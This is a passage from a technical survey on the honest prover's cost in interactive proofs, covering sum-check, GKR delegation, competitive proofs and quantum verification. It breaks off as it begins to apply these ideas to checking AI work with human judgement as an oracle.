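The two parties can't avoid this by switching to the polynomial that has degree 1 in every variable and agrees with the formula on zeros and ones. The verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at the end, and anyone who could do that quickly at any point could count the solutions without the prover. As Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, the number of solutions is 2ᵛ times the polynomial's value when every variable is 1/2. In the example, the degree-1 polynomial is x₁(1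 − x₂) + x₂x₃, which equals 1/2 at that point, so there are 8 × 1/2 = 4 solutions.

### Proving costs at least as much as deciding

If a problem has an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in polynomial time, then anyone can solve the problem without outside help. Given an input x, they run the prover and verifier on their own computer, pass the messages between them, and report whether the verifier accepts.

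If the claim about x is true, the verifier accepts, by completeness. If it is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, because the honest prover's program is one of the strategies that soundness covers. Repeating the conversation makes a wrong answer very unlikely. The procedure takes polynomial time, so the problem is in BPP.

The same argument works for any running time. Running the prover and verifier together a small number of times is enough to decide the problem, so when the verifier does very little work, the prover must do roughly as much as the best randomized algorithm for the problem.

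The simulation assumes that the prover starts with only x. A prover that already knows a round trip through a graph, or the prime factors of a number, can be much faster, because someone simulating it would have to find that information first. Goldreich points out that this is usual in cryptography, where people often prove that they carried out a computation correctly and still have the record of it.

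Deciding whether a formula has no solution is a problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short written proofs. It is also coNP-complete, meaning that any other problem in coNP can be translated into it. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) notes that a polynomial-time honest prover for any coNP-complete problem would place all of NP inside BPP, which most researchers consider false.

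If most researchers are right, this rules out polynomial time, but it leaves room for a prover that takes, say, 2^√v steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which is that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm that decides whether formulas with three variables per clause have a solution takes at least 2^(δv) steps in the worst case. Under the strong version, allowing longer clauses can bring δ arbitrarily close to 1.

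Because the simulation is randomized, the argument needs versions of these conjectures that also cover randomized algorithms. If those versions hold, every honest prover for unsatisfiable formulas needs exponential time in the worst case. Under the strong version, a prover that does about 2ᵛ work is close to the best possible for formulas with long clauses. Both conjectures are much stronger than P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

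### When deciding is enough

One can test whether proving takes much more work than deciding by giving the prover an oracle for the decision problem and checking whether it can do the rest in polynomial time. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, call an interactive proof competitive if its honest prover can do this.

The protocol for non-isomorphic graphs is competitive, since its prover only needs to test whether graphs are isomorphic. The claim that a formula has a solution also has a competitive proof. The prover asks the oracle whether the formula still has a solution when x₁ is true. If so, it keeps that value, and otherwise it makes x₁ false. It does the same for each remaining variable, asking one question per variable, and then sends the complete solution to the verifier.

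A sum-check prover with a #P oracle can also write its messages quickly, because every value it needs is a sum of exponentially many terms, each of which is easy to compute.

For PSPACE problems, the prover can compute each coefficient of its messages using polynomial memory, so an oracle for quantified formulas can supply the coefficients bit by bit. Goldreich remarks that one can't expect a weaker prover for PSPACE problems in general, because simulating the conversation decides the problem. In these cases, the prover's work is large because the problem is hard.

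### A problem that is harder to prove than to decide

Bellare and Goldwasser showed that some problems in NP probably have no competitive interactive proof. Their theorem needs an assumption about doubly exponential time, meaning 2^(c·2ⁿ) steps for some constant c. NEE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs that an algorithm can check in doubly exponential time, and BPEE is the class of problems that a coin-flipping algorithm can solve in that time with a small chance of error. If NEE is not contained in BPEE, then for some problem in NP, every honest prover needs more than the ability to decide the problem. For ordinary written proofs, the same conclusion follows from the weaker assumption that NEE differs from EE, the class of problems that an algorithm without coins can solve in doubly exponential time.

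The proof uses a problem with very few inputs that could have the answer "yes". To build one, it starts with a problem that is in NEE but not in BPEE, and pads each k-bit input with zeros to length 2^(2ᵏ). Doubly exponential time in k is polynomial in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP. It can't be in BPP, because the original problem would then be in BPEE. Only 31 padded inputs have length at most 65,536, one for each string of at most four bits.

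If the padded problem had a competitive interactive proof, an algorithm could simulate the prover and the verifier without the oracle. When the prover asks about a string that isn't a padded input, the algorithm answers "no". If the string is a padded input, it tries both answers. With 31 possible questions of this kind, there are at most 2³¹ combinations of answers, which is less than the square of the input length. The number of combinations stays polynomial for longer inputs.

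If the claim is true, all the answers in one of the combinations are correct, and the verifier almost certainly accepts. If the claim is false, wrong answers can only make the honest prover behave like a cheating one. Bellare and Goldwasser first repeat the protocol until its error is so small that a cheating prover will probably fail in every combination. The algorithm therefore puts the padded problem in BPP, which contradicts the assumption.

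A padded problem is artificial, so a natural example would be more interesting. Bellare and Goldwasser suggest the claim that x is a square modulo N. A square root of x is a very short written proof of this claim, but every proof they knew of required the prover to factor N. The opposite claim, that x is not a square, has the competitive proof from the 1985 paper, in which the prover only has to tell squares from non-squares. If the claim that x is a square has no competitive proof, then factoring does not reduce to telling squares from non-squares. They found a competitive proof for the case where N is a product of a fixed number of primes.

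### Formulas with no solution

A prover can establish any claim in coNP with sum-check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) translates the claim into a formula that has no solutions exactly when the claim is true, and the prover then proves that the number of solutions is zero. An NP oracle is enough to decide the claim, but the sum-check prover must be able to count solutions. By Toda's theorem, counting is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, of which NP and coNP are only the lowest levels.

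The honest prover has to count solutions even when the total is zero. Take the formula "x and not x and F", where F is any formula that doesn't contain x. A program can quickly detect that this formula has no solution, whatever F is. Its polynomial is x(1 − x) times the polynomial of F. When the prover leaves x open and adds up the rest, it gets K(X − X²), where K is the number of solutions of F. If F is "y or z", then K = 3 and the first message is 3X − 3X². This equals 0 at both X = 0 and X = 1, as it should, but the honest prover has to count the solutions of F to write it.

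A different protocol might avoid this. In 1992 Bellare and Goldwasser wrote that all known interactive proofs for coNP-complete problems required the prover to do more than decide the problem. In *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow listed a closely related problem among his favourite open questions. It concerns proofs in which the prover must fix all its answers in advance, which makes cheating harder. Even then, the known proofs for unsatisfiable formulas seemed to require a prover that can count solutions, or at least find the remainder when the count is divided by some fixed number. Nobody knew of one whose prover stayed within the polynomial hierarchy.

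The question matters for testing software. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a checker as a fast program that tests another program's answer by running that program on further inputs. If the program reports that a formula has a solution, the checker can use it to find the solution one variable at a time. If the program reports that there is none, the checker needs a proof that the program can supply, and sum-check requires sums that the program may not be able to compute. *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (Mahmoody and Xiao, 2010) returned to the question, but no protocol that closes the gap seems to have appeared since.

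The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Goldreich describes another standard, under which a prover counts as relatively efficient if its running time is polynomial in the time needed to decide the problem. If the exponential-time hypothesis is true, deciding takes at least 2^(δv) steps in the worst case, for some constant δ > 0. Since 2ᵛ is a fixed power of that, sum-check meets this standard. But the bound covers only the worst case, and a good program may settle a particular formula in seconds.

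### Provers that build on a solver

SAT solvers are programs that decide whether formulas have solutions. Engineers use them on formulas with far too many variables for anyone to list every assignment. When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can write a certificate for others to check. According to the 2024 paper by Czerner and colleagues, the largest certificates at recent solver competitions reach terabytes, and a few elsewhere have reached hundreds of terabytes. A client with a laptop can't check certificates that large, so interactive proofs look attractive. With the original protocols, however, a solver that finished quickly would still have to work through every assignment to prove its answer.

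They therefore compare the prover with a particular algorithm. On every input, the prover may take at most a polynomial factor longer than the algorithm. An earlier protocol by Couillard and others met this standard for an algorithm based on decision diagrams. The 2024 protocol meets it for a version of the 1960s Davis–Putnam procedure, which uses resolution. Resolution derives "A or B" from the clauses "x or A" and "not x or B". If it derives an empty clause, the formula has no solution. The usual arithmetization doesn't follow these steps, so the researchers had to devise another in which operations on polynomials mirror the operations on clauses.

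Modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam. The 2026 protocol works with any resolution refutation, including the much shorter ones that modern solvers produce. The provers' time is at most proportional to the number of variables times the length of the refutation. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, proving took about 150 times as long as solving with picosat. This overhead is considerable, but far smaller than that of building a table, which would have about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ entries for 250 variables. The verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker.

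In exchange, the verifier has to question two provers that can't communicate. Czerner and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can't confirm this, and they recommend such protocols for catching errors but not for defending against an attacker. The protocol also can't help when the refutation itself is enormous. Some formulas, such as those stating that more pigeons than holes can each have their own hole, have only exponentially long resolution refutations.

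### Changing the protocol can raise the cost

Two protocols for the same claim can require very different amounts of work from the honest prover. Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to turn any secret-coin protocol into a public-coin one, but their method can increase the prover's work enormously.

The graphs that differ are a good example. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, describe the conversion for two graphs without symmetries. If the graphs have 20 vertices and are not isomorphic, the verifier could send any of 2 × 20! different shuffled copies, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁸. If they are isomorphic, there are only half as many. So the prover can establish the claim by showing that the larger number is correct, and this requires no secrets:

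1. The verifier publicly picks a random hash function, which turns each shuffled copy into a short string, and a random target string.
2. The prover looks for a copy that hashes to the target, and sends it with the relabelling that produced it.
3. The verifier checks both. A suitable copy is more likely to exist when there are more copies to choose from, so success is evidence for the larger number. The full protocol first widens the gap between the two numbers to make this evidence strong.

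With secret coins, the prover had to run one isomorphism test per copy. Now it has to search an enormous set for a copy with the right hash, and being able to test for isomorphism doesn't narrow the search. Arnon and Rothblum say that a straightforward version of the general conversion takes the prover exponential time.

Vadhan (2000), in *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, proved that any general conversion of this kind must sometimes increase the prover's work by more than a polynomial factor if it uses the original prover and verifier only as black boxes, running them without examining their internal details. He made a similar argument about a standard method for ensuring that the verifier never rejects a true claim.

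Vadhan's result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which much of cryptography depends on. Arnon and Rothblum proved a partial converse. If a certain type of one-way function does not exist, then protocols with a polynomial-time prover and a small enough error can switch to public coins and keep the prover polynomial-time. They also showed that an individual protocol has an efficient conversion if an algorithm can efficiently estimate how many of the verifier's possible coin sequences fit the conversation so far. Such an algorithm always exists when the verifier flips only about log n coins, because it can list every sequence.

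One can also get public coins by treating the original protocol as a PSPACE problem and applying Shamir's theorem. But the new prover then has to solve PSPACE problems, even if the original prover did little work.

### When the honest prover is a quantum computer

A quantum computer can solve some problems, such as factoring, much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. For other quantum computations, someone without a quantum computer may have no obvious way to check the result. Sum-check makes this possible in principle, because the probability that a quantum computer gives a certain output can be written as a sum over exponentially many paths through the computation, and a prover can prove the value of that sum.

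As far as anyone knows, the quantum computer that did the calculation can't act as the prover. Each run produces one random output with the right probabilities, but the sum-check prover needs the exact values of exponentially large sums. Computing them requires solving counting problems that most researchers believe are too hard for quantum computers. The simulation argument doesn't require so strong a prover. It implies only that if a quantum computer can do the proving, then a quantum computer can also decide the problem, and here we already assume that it can.

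Urmila Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) gives a protocol in which the honest prover is an efficient quantum computer and the verifier is an ordinary one. The prover prepares a quantum state that encodes the computation and commits to it using functions that the verifier supplies and only the verifier can invert. The verifier chooses one of two kinds of measurement for each part of the state and hides these choices from the prover in the functions. After the prover commits, the verifier announces one of two kinds of round for the whole state. In a test round, the verifier checks that the commitment is valid. In the other kind, the prover measures every part in the same way, and the verifier uses its secret information to decode the answers into the results of the measurements it chose.

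Mahadev's protocol is an argument system. Its soundness rests on the assumption that quantum computers can't efficiently solve "learning with errors", the problem of recovering a hidden list of numbers from linear equations with small random errors. A prover that could solve it might convince the verifier of a false result. Mahadev did not settle whether an efficient quantum prover can convince an ordinary verifier when soundness must hold against every possible cheating prover.

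Argument systems can also reduce the prover's work for formulas with no solution. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* showed how to produce a short certificate for the result of any computation, given a random oracle or a new complexity assumption. The prover can therefore start from whatever computation established that the formula has no solution, and doesn't have to count anything.

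## How cheap can honest proving be when the problem itself is tractable?

Many computations worth checking are feasible but take a lot of computing. A company may send billions of transactions to a cloud service and want to know that the results are right without repeating the work. In this setting, which computer scientists call delegation, the prover runs the computation for the verifier and then proves that the answer is correct. Once the computation is written as additions and multiplications, proving with the best protocols takes a small multiple of the work of running it, and the verifier does little more than read the input.

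*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, sets two efficiency requirements for interactive proofs of tractable problems. The honest prover must run in polynomial time, and the verifier must need far less time than the computation itself takes. A proof that meets both is called doubly efficient. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

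If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time verifier could simulate it and solve the problem alone, so the protocol is only worth running for the time it saves the verifier. The prover also can't rely on secrets, such as the factors of a number it chose, because the input comes from outside, perhaps from the verifier.

One of the paper's examples is SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contained nothing without analyzing it. In another example, a cheap sensor has to check the digital signature on an access card but is too slow to do the arithmetic, so it sends the work to a remote computer.

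### When sum-check is enough

The sum-check prover must add 2ᵛ terms, but if v is only a few times log n, 2ᵛ is polynomial in n. For a fixed t, Goldreich uses this to prove that a graph contains no t vertices that are all joined to each other.

Take t = 3 and a graph with 1,024 vertices, each labelled with ten bits. Let E(x, y) be the polynomial of degree 1 in each of its 20 variables that equals 1 if an edge joins x and y, and 0 if not. The product E(x, y)E(y, z)E(x, z) equals 1 exactly when x, y and z form a triangle. Its sum over all 2³⁰ triples is six times the number of triangles, because each triangle appears in six orders. The prover can therefore use 30 rounds of sum-check to prove the exact number of triangles, including zero.

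The prover evaluates the product about 3.2 × 10⁹ times, which is feasible. At the end, the verifier needs the value of E at three random points, and it can compute each one by going through the list of edges. With 50,000 edges, this takes about 6 million multiplications.

The method works when the answer is a sum of many simple, separate terms. But in most programs, later steps use the results of earlier ones, and the verifier doesn't have those results.

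### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, usually called GKR, handles computations whose steps depend on each other. The computation must be written as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications called gates. The gates form layers, and each gate takes two values from the layer before it. The circuit's size S is the number of gates, and its depth D is the number of layers.

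The prover first states the output. The verifier can't check it directly, so sum-check turns the claim about the output into a claim about the layer that feeds it. This repeats layer by layer until the claim is about the inputs, which the verifier knows.

These claims have to be short, because the verifier doesn't have time to read a million gate values. The protocol therefore describes each layer by a polynomial. In a layer with 2²⁰ gates, every gate has a 20-bit label, and exactly one polynomial in 20 variables, with degree at most 1 in each, equals every gate's value at that gate's label. A claim about a layer gives the value of this polynomial at one random point. If even one gate value were wrong, the resulting polynomial would differ from the correct one at almost every point.

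For example, suppose a circuit multiplies 3 by 5 and 2 by 4, then adds the products to get 23. The polynomial for the two products is V(p) = 15 − 7p, which equals 15 at p = 0 and 8 at p = 1. The polynomial for the four inputs is U(p, q) = 3 − p + 2q, where p selects the product and q selects the factor, so U(1, 0) = 2.

The next step needs a formula that connects the two layers. Each product is U(p, 0) times U(p, 1), so

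V(z) = the sum over p = 0 and 1 of w(z, p) · U(p, 0) · U(p, 1),

where w(z, p) = (1 − z)(1 − p) + zp. This factor equals 1 when z and p are the same bit and 0 when they are different bits, so the formula is correct at z = 0 and z = 1. Both sides have degree at most 1 in z, so they agree everywhere. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gives this formula for circuits that multiply in pairs.

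Working modulo 101, the conversation goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the output is 23 and sends 15 − 7X. The values at 0 and 1 are 15 and 8, which add up to 23. The verifier picks 4, and the new claim is V(4) = −13.
2. Since w(4, p) = 7p − 3, the prover sends (7X − 3)(3 − X)(5 − X), multiplied out as 7X³ − 59X² + 129X − 45. The values at 0 and 1 are −45 and 32, which add up to −13. The verifier picks 2, where the polynomial equals 33.
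3. The prover states that U(2, 0) = 1 and U(2, 1) = 3. The verifier computes w(4, 2) = 11 and checks that 11 × 1 × 3 = 33.
4. There are now two claims about U, and the verifier wants only one. The prover sends U(2, Y) as a polynomial in Y, which is 1 + 2Y. The verifier checks that it equals 1 at Y = 0 and 3 at Y = 1, and picks Y = 5. The remaining claim is U(2, 5) = 11.
5. The verifier knows the inputs, so it computes 3 − 2 + 10 = 11 and accepts.

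A prover that claimed 24 could start with 16 − 8X. Unless the first challenge was 1, it would then have to defend a false claim about the products, and after that, almost certainly, a false claim about the inputs.

Step 4 merges the two claims into one, as in the protocol for the permanent, so that the number of claims doesn't double at each layer. In general, the two claims concern two random points, and the prover merges them by sending the polynomial's values along the line through those points.

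### Circuits with any wiring

In the example, a gate's label determined the labels of its two inputs. For other circuits, GKR uses two functions that record the wiring. The function add(p, b, c) equals 1 if gate p adds gates b and c from the next layer back, and 0 otherwise, and mult(p, b, c) does the same for multiplication. The claim about a layer at the point z is then a claim about the sum of

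w(z, p) · [add(p, b, c) · (V(b) + V(c)) + mult(p, b, c) · V(b) · V(c)]

over all labels p, b and c, where V now belongs to the next layer back and w has one factor for each bit of the label.

At the end of each sum-check, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomials for add and mult at a random point, and it may not have time to read the circuit. If the wiring follows a simple pattern, these polynomials usually have short formulas. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover any circuit that a program can generate with memory proportional to log S. For these circuits, the verifier asks the prover for the values of add and mult, and the prover proves them with a second run of the protocol on a simpler circuit. Goldreich avoids this extra proof by using a universal circuit, which first builds the required circuit and then runs it. The universal circuit is larger, but its wiring is simple.

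For a circuit with no pattern, the verifier can compute the wiring values before it has an input, because the random points depend only on its coins. This takes about as long as running the circuit once. The verifier can use the same values to check many inputs, but it has to check them all at the same time. Thaler points out that if the verifier checked them one after another, the prover would know the random points after the first check and could cheat on the rest.

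### A circuit with a billion gates

Suppose a circuit has S = 10⁹ gates in D = 1,000 layers of about a million each, and takes n = 10⁶ numbers as input. Gate labels have 20 bits, so the sum for each layer has 60 variables. The protocol takes about 60,000 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. Including the polynomials that merge the claims, the prover sends about 200,000 numbers, or 1.6 megabytes at eight bytes each. If the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

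The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues bounds the verifier's time by n times a polynomial in D and log S. Thaler gives a tighter bound of n + D log S, up to logarithmic factors in n. Here n is a million and D log S is about 30,000, so the verifier spends nearly all of its time processing the input. Evaluating the input polynomial takes about 3 million multiplications, and checking the 1,000 layers adds a few hundred thousand more if the wiring is regular. Running the circuit would take a billion operations, about 300 times as many as verifying the proof.

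The verifier doesn't have to store the input. If it flips its coins in advance and keeps the results secret, it can compute the polynomial's value at a random point while uploading the data, storing only that point and a running total. This takes somewhat longer, about n log n steps.

How much work the verifier saves depends on the circuit's depth, D. If the same billion gates formed a single chain, each needing the previous one's result, D would also be a billion. The verifier would have to check at least one message per gate, so running the circuit itself would be quicker. GKR suits computations that finish quickly when split among many processors.

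### Long computations with little memory

Some computations take many sequential steps but need little memory. GKR can handle them once they are translated into shallow circuits, but the prover's time then grows exponentially with the memory. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gives a protocol for these computations in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the number of rounds doesn't grow with the input. The verifier's time is about n plus a polynomial in the memory times nᵟ, where δ is any positive constant chosen in advance.

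Proofs for long computations can be built up in stages from proofs for shorter ones. Suppose we have a proof for computations of T steps and want one for kT steps. The prover sends the computer's state at k − 1 intermediate points, which splits the computation into k parts of T steps each. Proving every part separately would multiply the verifier's work by k. Checking a few random parts would take little work, but it would probably miss a single false one.

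Reingold and colleagues showed how to verify all k parts of a computation together with much less than k times the work of verifying one. Their method needs proofs in which the prover has only one acceptable way to answer, and a prover that departs from it will probably fail even if the claim is true. This keeps the prover from adjusting its answers about the true parts to cover up a false one. The verifier reads only a few bits of each conversation. This number grows each time the computation gets longer, so a further step reduces it again but makes the messages longer.

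A constant number of rounds can still be large. Goldreich gives the number as exponential in 1/δ, with further factors in the exponent, and puts the verifier's time at about n + memory² · nᵟ. With n = 10⁶, a memory of 500 bits and δ = 0.1, the second term is about a million, so the verifier's time is only about 2n. But 1/δ is then 10, and e¹⁰ is already about 22,000 rounds, before counting the further factors. A larger δ reduces the number of rounds but increases the verifier's time.

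The theorem in Goldreich's survey covers only computations that use less memory than the square root of n. Nobody knows whether every polynomial-time computation with memory proportional to n has a doubly-efficient proof. Problems that need much more memory than that cannot have one, because we can decide any problem with such a proof by going through all the verifier's possible conversations, which takes about as much memory as a single short conversation.

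### Can a proof be as cheap as checking one random step?

Cut-and-choose is a much simpler way to check a long computation. The prover sends the state at the halfway point, and the verifier picks one half at random to examine. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, which the verifier checks. For a computation of T steps, this takes log T rounds. The honest prover only has to run the computation and send messages whose total length is the memory size times log T.

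A cheating prover almost always succeeds. It can put its one mistake in either half of the computation, and once the verifier picks the other half, every remaining claim is true. For a computation of T steps, the verifier may catch a false claim with a probability of only 1/T. If T = 2³⁰, about a billion steps, the verifier would need roughly 740 million repetitions to have an even chance of catching it, which would take far more work than running the computation.

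*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) shows that one-way functions are enough to build argument systems that match these bounds, up to polynomial factors, with only a negligible chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. The honest prover takes time polynomial in T. The verifier's time is proportional to (memory + n) times a polynomial in log T and a security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography.

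Joe Kilian had already achieved this in 1992, without dependence on memory, but his protocol needs collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Assuming that such functions exist is stronger than assuming that one-way functions exist.

The difference matters because the prover has to commit to the transcript of the computation without sending it. It hashes neighbouring pieces of the transcript together, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single string, the root, is left. It can later reveal any piece together with the few hashes that connect it to the root. If the hash function is collision-resistant, the root commits the prover to whatever data it hashed. With the weaker hashing that one-way functions give, a prover that sends the correct root can't later reveal false pieces, but one that sends a wrong root might be able to reveal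 anything.

Rothblum divides the computation into many stretches, each with its own root. If many roots are wrong, a small random sample of stretches probably includes one with a wrong root, and the protocol can examine the sample more closely. If only a few are wrong, the protocol narrows the claim down to a small set of stretches whose roots are probably all correct. Those roots force the prover to reveal true values, which exposes the error. The verifier doesn't know which case it is in, so the protocol covers both at once.

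No one yet knows whether a proof that is sound against every prover can match cut-and-choose. The resource use of Rothblum's best unconditional protocol grows with the memory times exp(O(√log T)), a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of T but faster than any power of log T.

### Bringing down the prover's overhead

Goldwasser and colleagues required only that the honest prover's time be polynomial in S. A prover that computes the sum directly from its definition adds one term for every combination of three labels. In the circuit with a billion gates, that is about 10¹⁸ terms for each of 1,000 layers, which would take a computer handling a billion terms per second more than 30,000 years. In the worst case, when the gates are concentrated in a few layers, the work grows like S³.

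Nearly all of these terms are zero, because each gate has only one pair of inputs. In *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011) reduced the prover's time to the order of S log S by going through the gates instead of the combinations. Each gate contributes to only one term of the sum in any round, so the prover can make one pass over the gates per round, adding each gate's contribution to its term.

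The remaining factor of log S still adds a lot of work. For example, a layer of 2²⁰ gates can have a sum with 60 variables. Each round halves the number of possible terms, but after 40 rounds there are still 2²⁰ of them, enough for every gate to have its own. The prover therefore has to go through all the gates about 40 times before the work per round starts to shrink.

Thaler's solution uses a sum with fewer variables when the wiring is regular, as in the example with two products. A gate's label then determines its inputs, so the sum runs only over p, which has 20 variables. The prover can again keep the values in a table that halves after every round, so it handles only about 2²¹ entries in total. Its time over the whole circuit is proportional to S.

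Libra, a 2019 system by Tiancheng Xie and colleagues, achieved linear prover time for layered circuits with any wiring. It handles the two input labels, b and c, one at a time. For a multiplication layer, the prover first makes a table whose entry for each b is the weighted sum of the values V(c) of all the gates paired with b. One pass through the gates fills the table. The sum now runs over b alone, and the prover can halve its tables after every round. Once b is fixed, the prover makes a similar table for c. The verifier still has to evaluate the wiring polynomials.

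A program that applies the same calculation to many pieces of data has another kind of regularity. The calculation may have irregular wiring, but its copies don't interact. For B copies of a circuit of size S, Thaler's protocol lets the verifier preprocess the wiring of one copy instead of all B. The prover takes time proportional to B · S · log S, so its overhead relative to evaluating the circuits doesn't increase with B.

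### Matrix multiplication

For some problems, the prover doesn't have to use a circuit. In Thaler's protocol for multiplying two N × N matrices, the prover can compute the product with any algorithm and then prove it correct in about N² additional steps. The standard algorithm takes N³ multiplications, so the proof adds proportionally less work as the matrices grow.

Each matrix becomes a polynomial whose variables are the bits of the row and column numbers. An entry of C is the sum of products of entries from a row of A and a column of B. The same relation holds at any random point, so for a random row r and column s,

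C(r, s) = the sum over all k of A(r, k) · B(k, s).

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the verifier picks r = 2 and s = 3. Then "row 2" of A is −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, or (5, 6), and "column 3" of B is −2 times the first column plus 3 times the second, or (8, 10). Their dot product is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, and combining the entries of C with the same weights also gives 100.

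To prove this sum, the prover sends (5 + X)(8 + 2X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60. The verifier picks a challenge and evaluates the polynomials of A and B at one point each. For larger matrices, sum-check takes log N rounds, and the prover's main task is to combine the rows of A and the columns of B. For N = 512, combining them takes about 520,000 multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes 134 million.

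In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check matrix multiplication with as little work as Thaler's protocol, by having the verifier multiply the matrices by a random vector. Thaler's protocol is more useful inside longer computations. The verifier needs the value of the product C at only one point, so when one multiplication uses the result of another, the prover doesn't have to send the intermediate matrices. Thaler uses this to prove the diameter of a graph, which is the greatest distance between any two vertices. The prover does little more work than the best known algorithm for finding the diameter, and the messages are very short.

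### Measured overheads

In 2013, Thaler timed his general protocol for regular circuits on an Intel Xeon workstation and compared it with an improved version of the program by Cormode and colleagues. The tasks were to multiply two 512 × 512 matrices, using a circuit instead of the special protocol for matrix multiplication, and to count the non-zero entries in a list of about a million numbers.

| | Matrix product | Non-zero entries |
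|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 1.53 s | under 0.01 s |
| Evaluating the circuit | 6.07 s | 1.88 s |
| Earlier prover | 9,759 s | 3,400 s |
| Thaler's prover | 37.85 s | 17.28 s |
| Verifier | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |

The new prover was about 200 to 260 times as fast as the earlier one. It took six times as long as evaluating the circuit for the matrices and nine times as long for the list. But it was 25 times slower than an ordinary program for the matrices and more than 1,700 times slower for the list.

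The large difference comes from writing the problem as a circuit. An ordinary program can test whether a number is zero in one step, but a circuit can only add and multiply. Thaler's circuit therefore raises each number to the power p − 1, which gives 1 modulo the prime p for every number except zero. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this takes about 120 multiplications. Thaler notes that the ordinary program's time excludes the work of assembling the list from a stream of data, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the prover. But a verifier that already had the list would have been faster counting the nonzero entries itself.

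The verifier did save time on the matrices. The prover and verifier needed 236 rounds and exchanged 5.48 kilobytes in addition to the 2-megabyte answer.

Much of the prover's work can run in parallel. On a graphics processor, the proof for the matrices took 1.29 seconds, not counting the time to evaluate the circuit. But the processor had only 6 gigabytes of memory, and larger matrices didn't fit. When a prover has to store every gate value, memory can limit the size of the problem before time does, which is another reason to avoid the circuit when multiplying matrices.

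Programs with many branches are harder to turn into efficient circuits. According to Thaler, a comparison by Victor Vu and others found GKR much more efficient for programs with simple control flow, while an argument system called Zaatar was better suited to complicated ones.

### The extra cost of commitments and secrecy

These timings cover only the arithmetic of sum-check and GKR. The verifier knows the whole input, and the prover hides nothing. If the input includes the prover's private data, such as a company's records, the verifier can't evaluate the input polynomial at the end of the protocol.

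When the prover has a private input, it has to commit to that input at the start by sending a short string that prevents it from changing the input later. The prover can use a tree of hashes for this, but the tree only lets it reveal individual entries. In GKR, the verifier needs the value of a polynomial at a random point, so the prover has to use a more elaborate scheme called a polynomial commitment. Cryptographic operations are usually much slower than the additions and multiplications in sum-check, so the prover's running time depends mainly on how much data it has to commit to. In GKR, it commits only to the private input, because the protocol reduces every claim about the intermediate layers to a claim about the inputs. In Kilian's protocol, the prover has to write out and hash an encoded proof of the entire computation.

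Short commitments also weaken soundness, because a prover with enough computing power could find two sets of data that fit the same string, so the result is an argument system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that short arguments of this kind, known as SNARGs and SNARKs, are already widely used.

A commitment alone doesn't keep the data secret, because the prover's answers during the protocol can reveal something about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues, like Reingold and colleagues, add secrecy by having the prover put every answer in a sealed commitment, while the verifier sends its random challenges as usual. At the end, the prover shows that the verifier would have accepted the sealed answers, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that this claim is true. The proof only has to cover the verifier's calculations, which take a few million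 operations for the circuit with a billion gates.

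## Why do these proofs break down when the answer depends on human judgement?

In the protocols so far, the verifier could read the whole computation as a formula, a circuit or a program. Many questions about the work of AI systems can't be written this way. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AI system drafts a long legal contract and we want to know whether every passage is sound. Nobody can write out the rule a lawyer uses to decide that a passage is sound, but we can show the lawyer a passage and ask.

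Complexity theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a function O that every party can query and nobody can inspect. Each query counts as one step, however hard the question is. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving treat an AI system's work as a computation in which humans can judge each step, and human judgement is the oracle. The oracle could also be a laboratory or a database such as the web. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a test of whether a drug candidate binds to its target.

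The verifier can check any single answer by asking the oracle directly. But a computation may use a million answers, and human judgements are slow and expensive, so a useful protocol has to let the verifier check the result with only a few judgements.

### Where sum-check gets stuck

For example, a contract might have eight passages, numbered 000 to 111 in binary. O(x₁, x₂, x₃) is 1 if the lawyer approves passage x₁x₂x₃ and 0 if not. The prover claims that the lawyer would approve all eight, so the values of O add up to 8. Sum-check begins as usual, modulo 101, and the verifier picks the challenges 5, 3 and 2.

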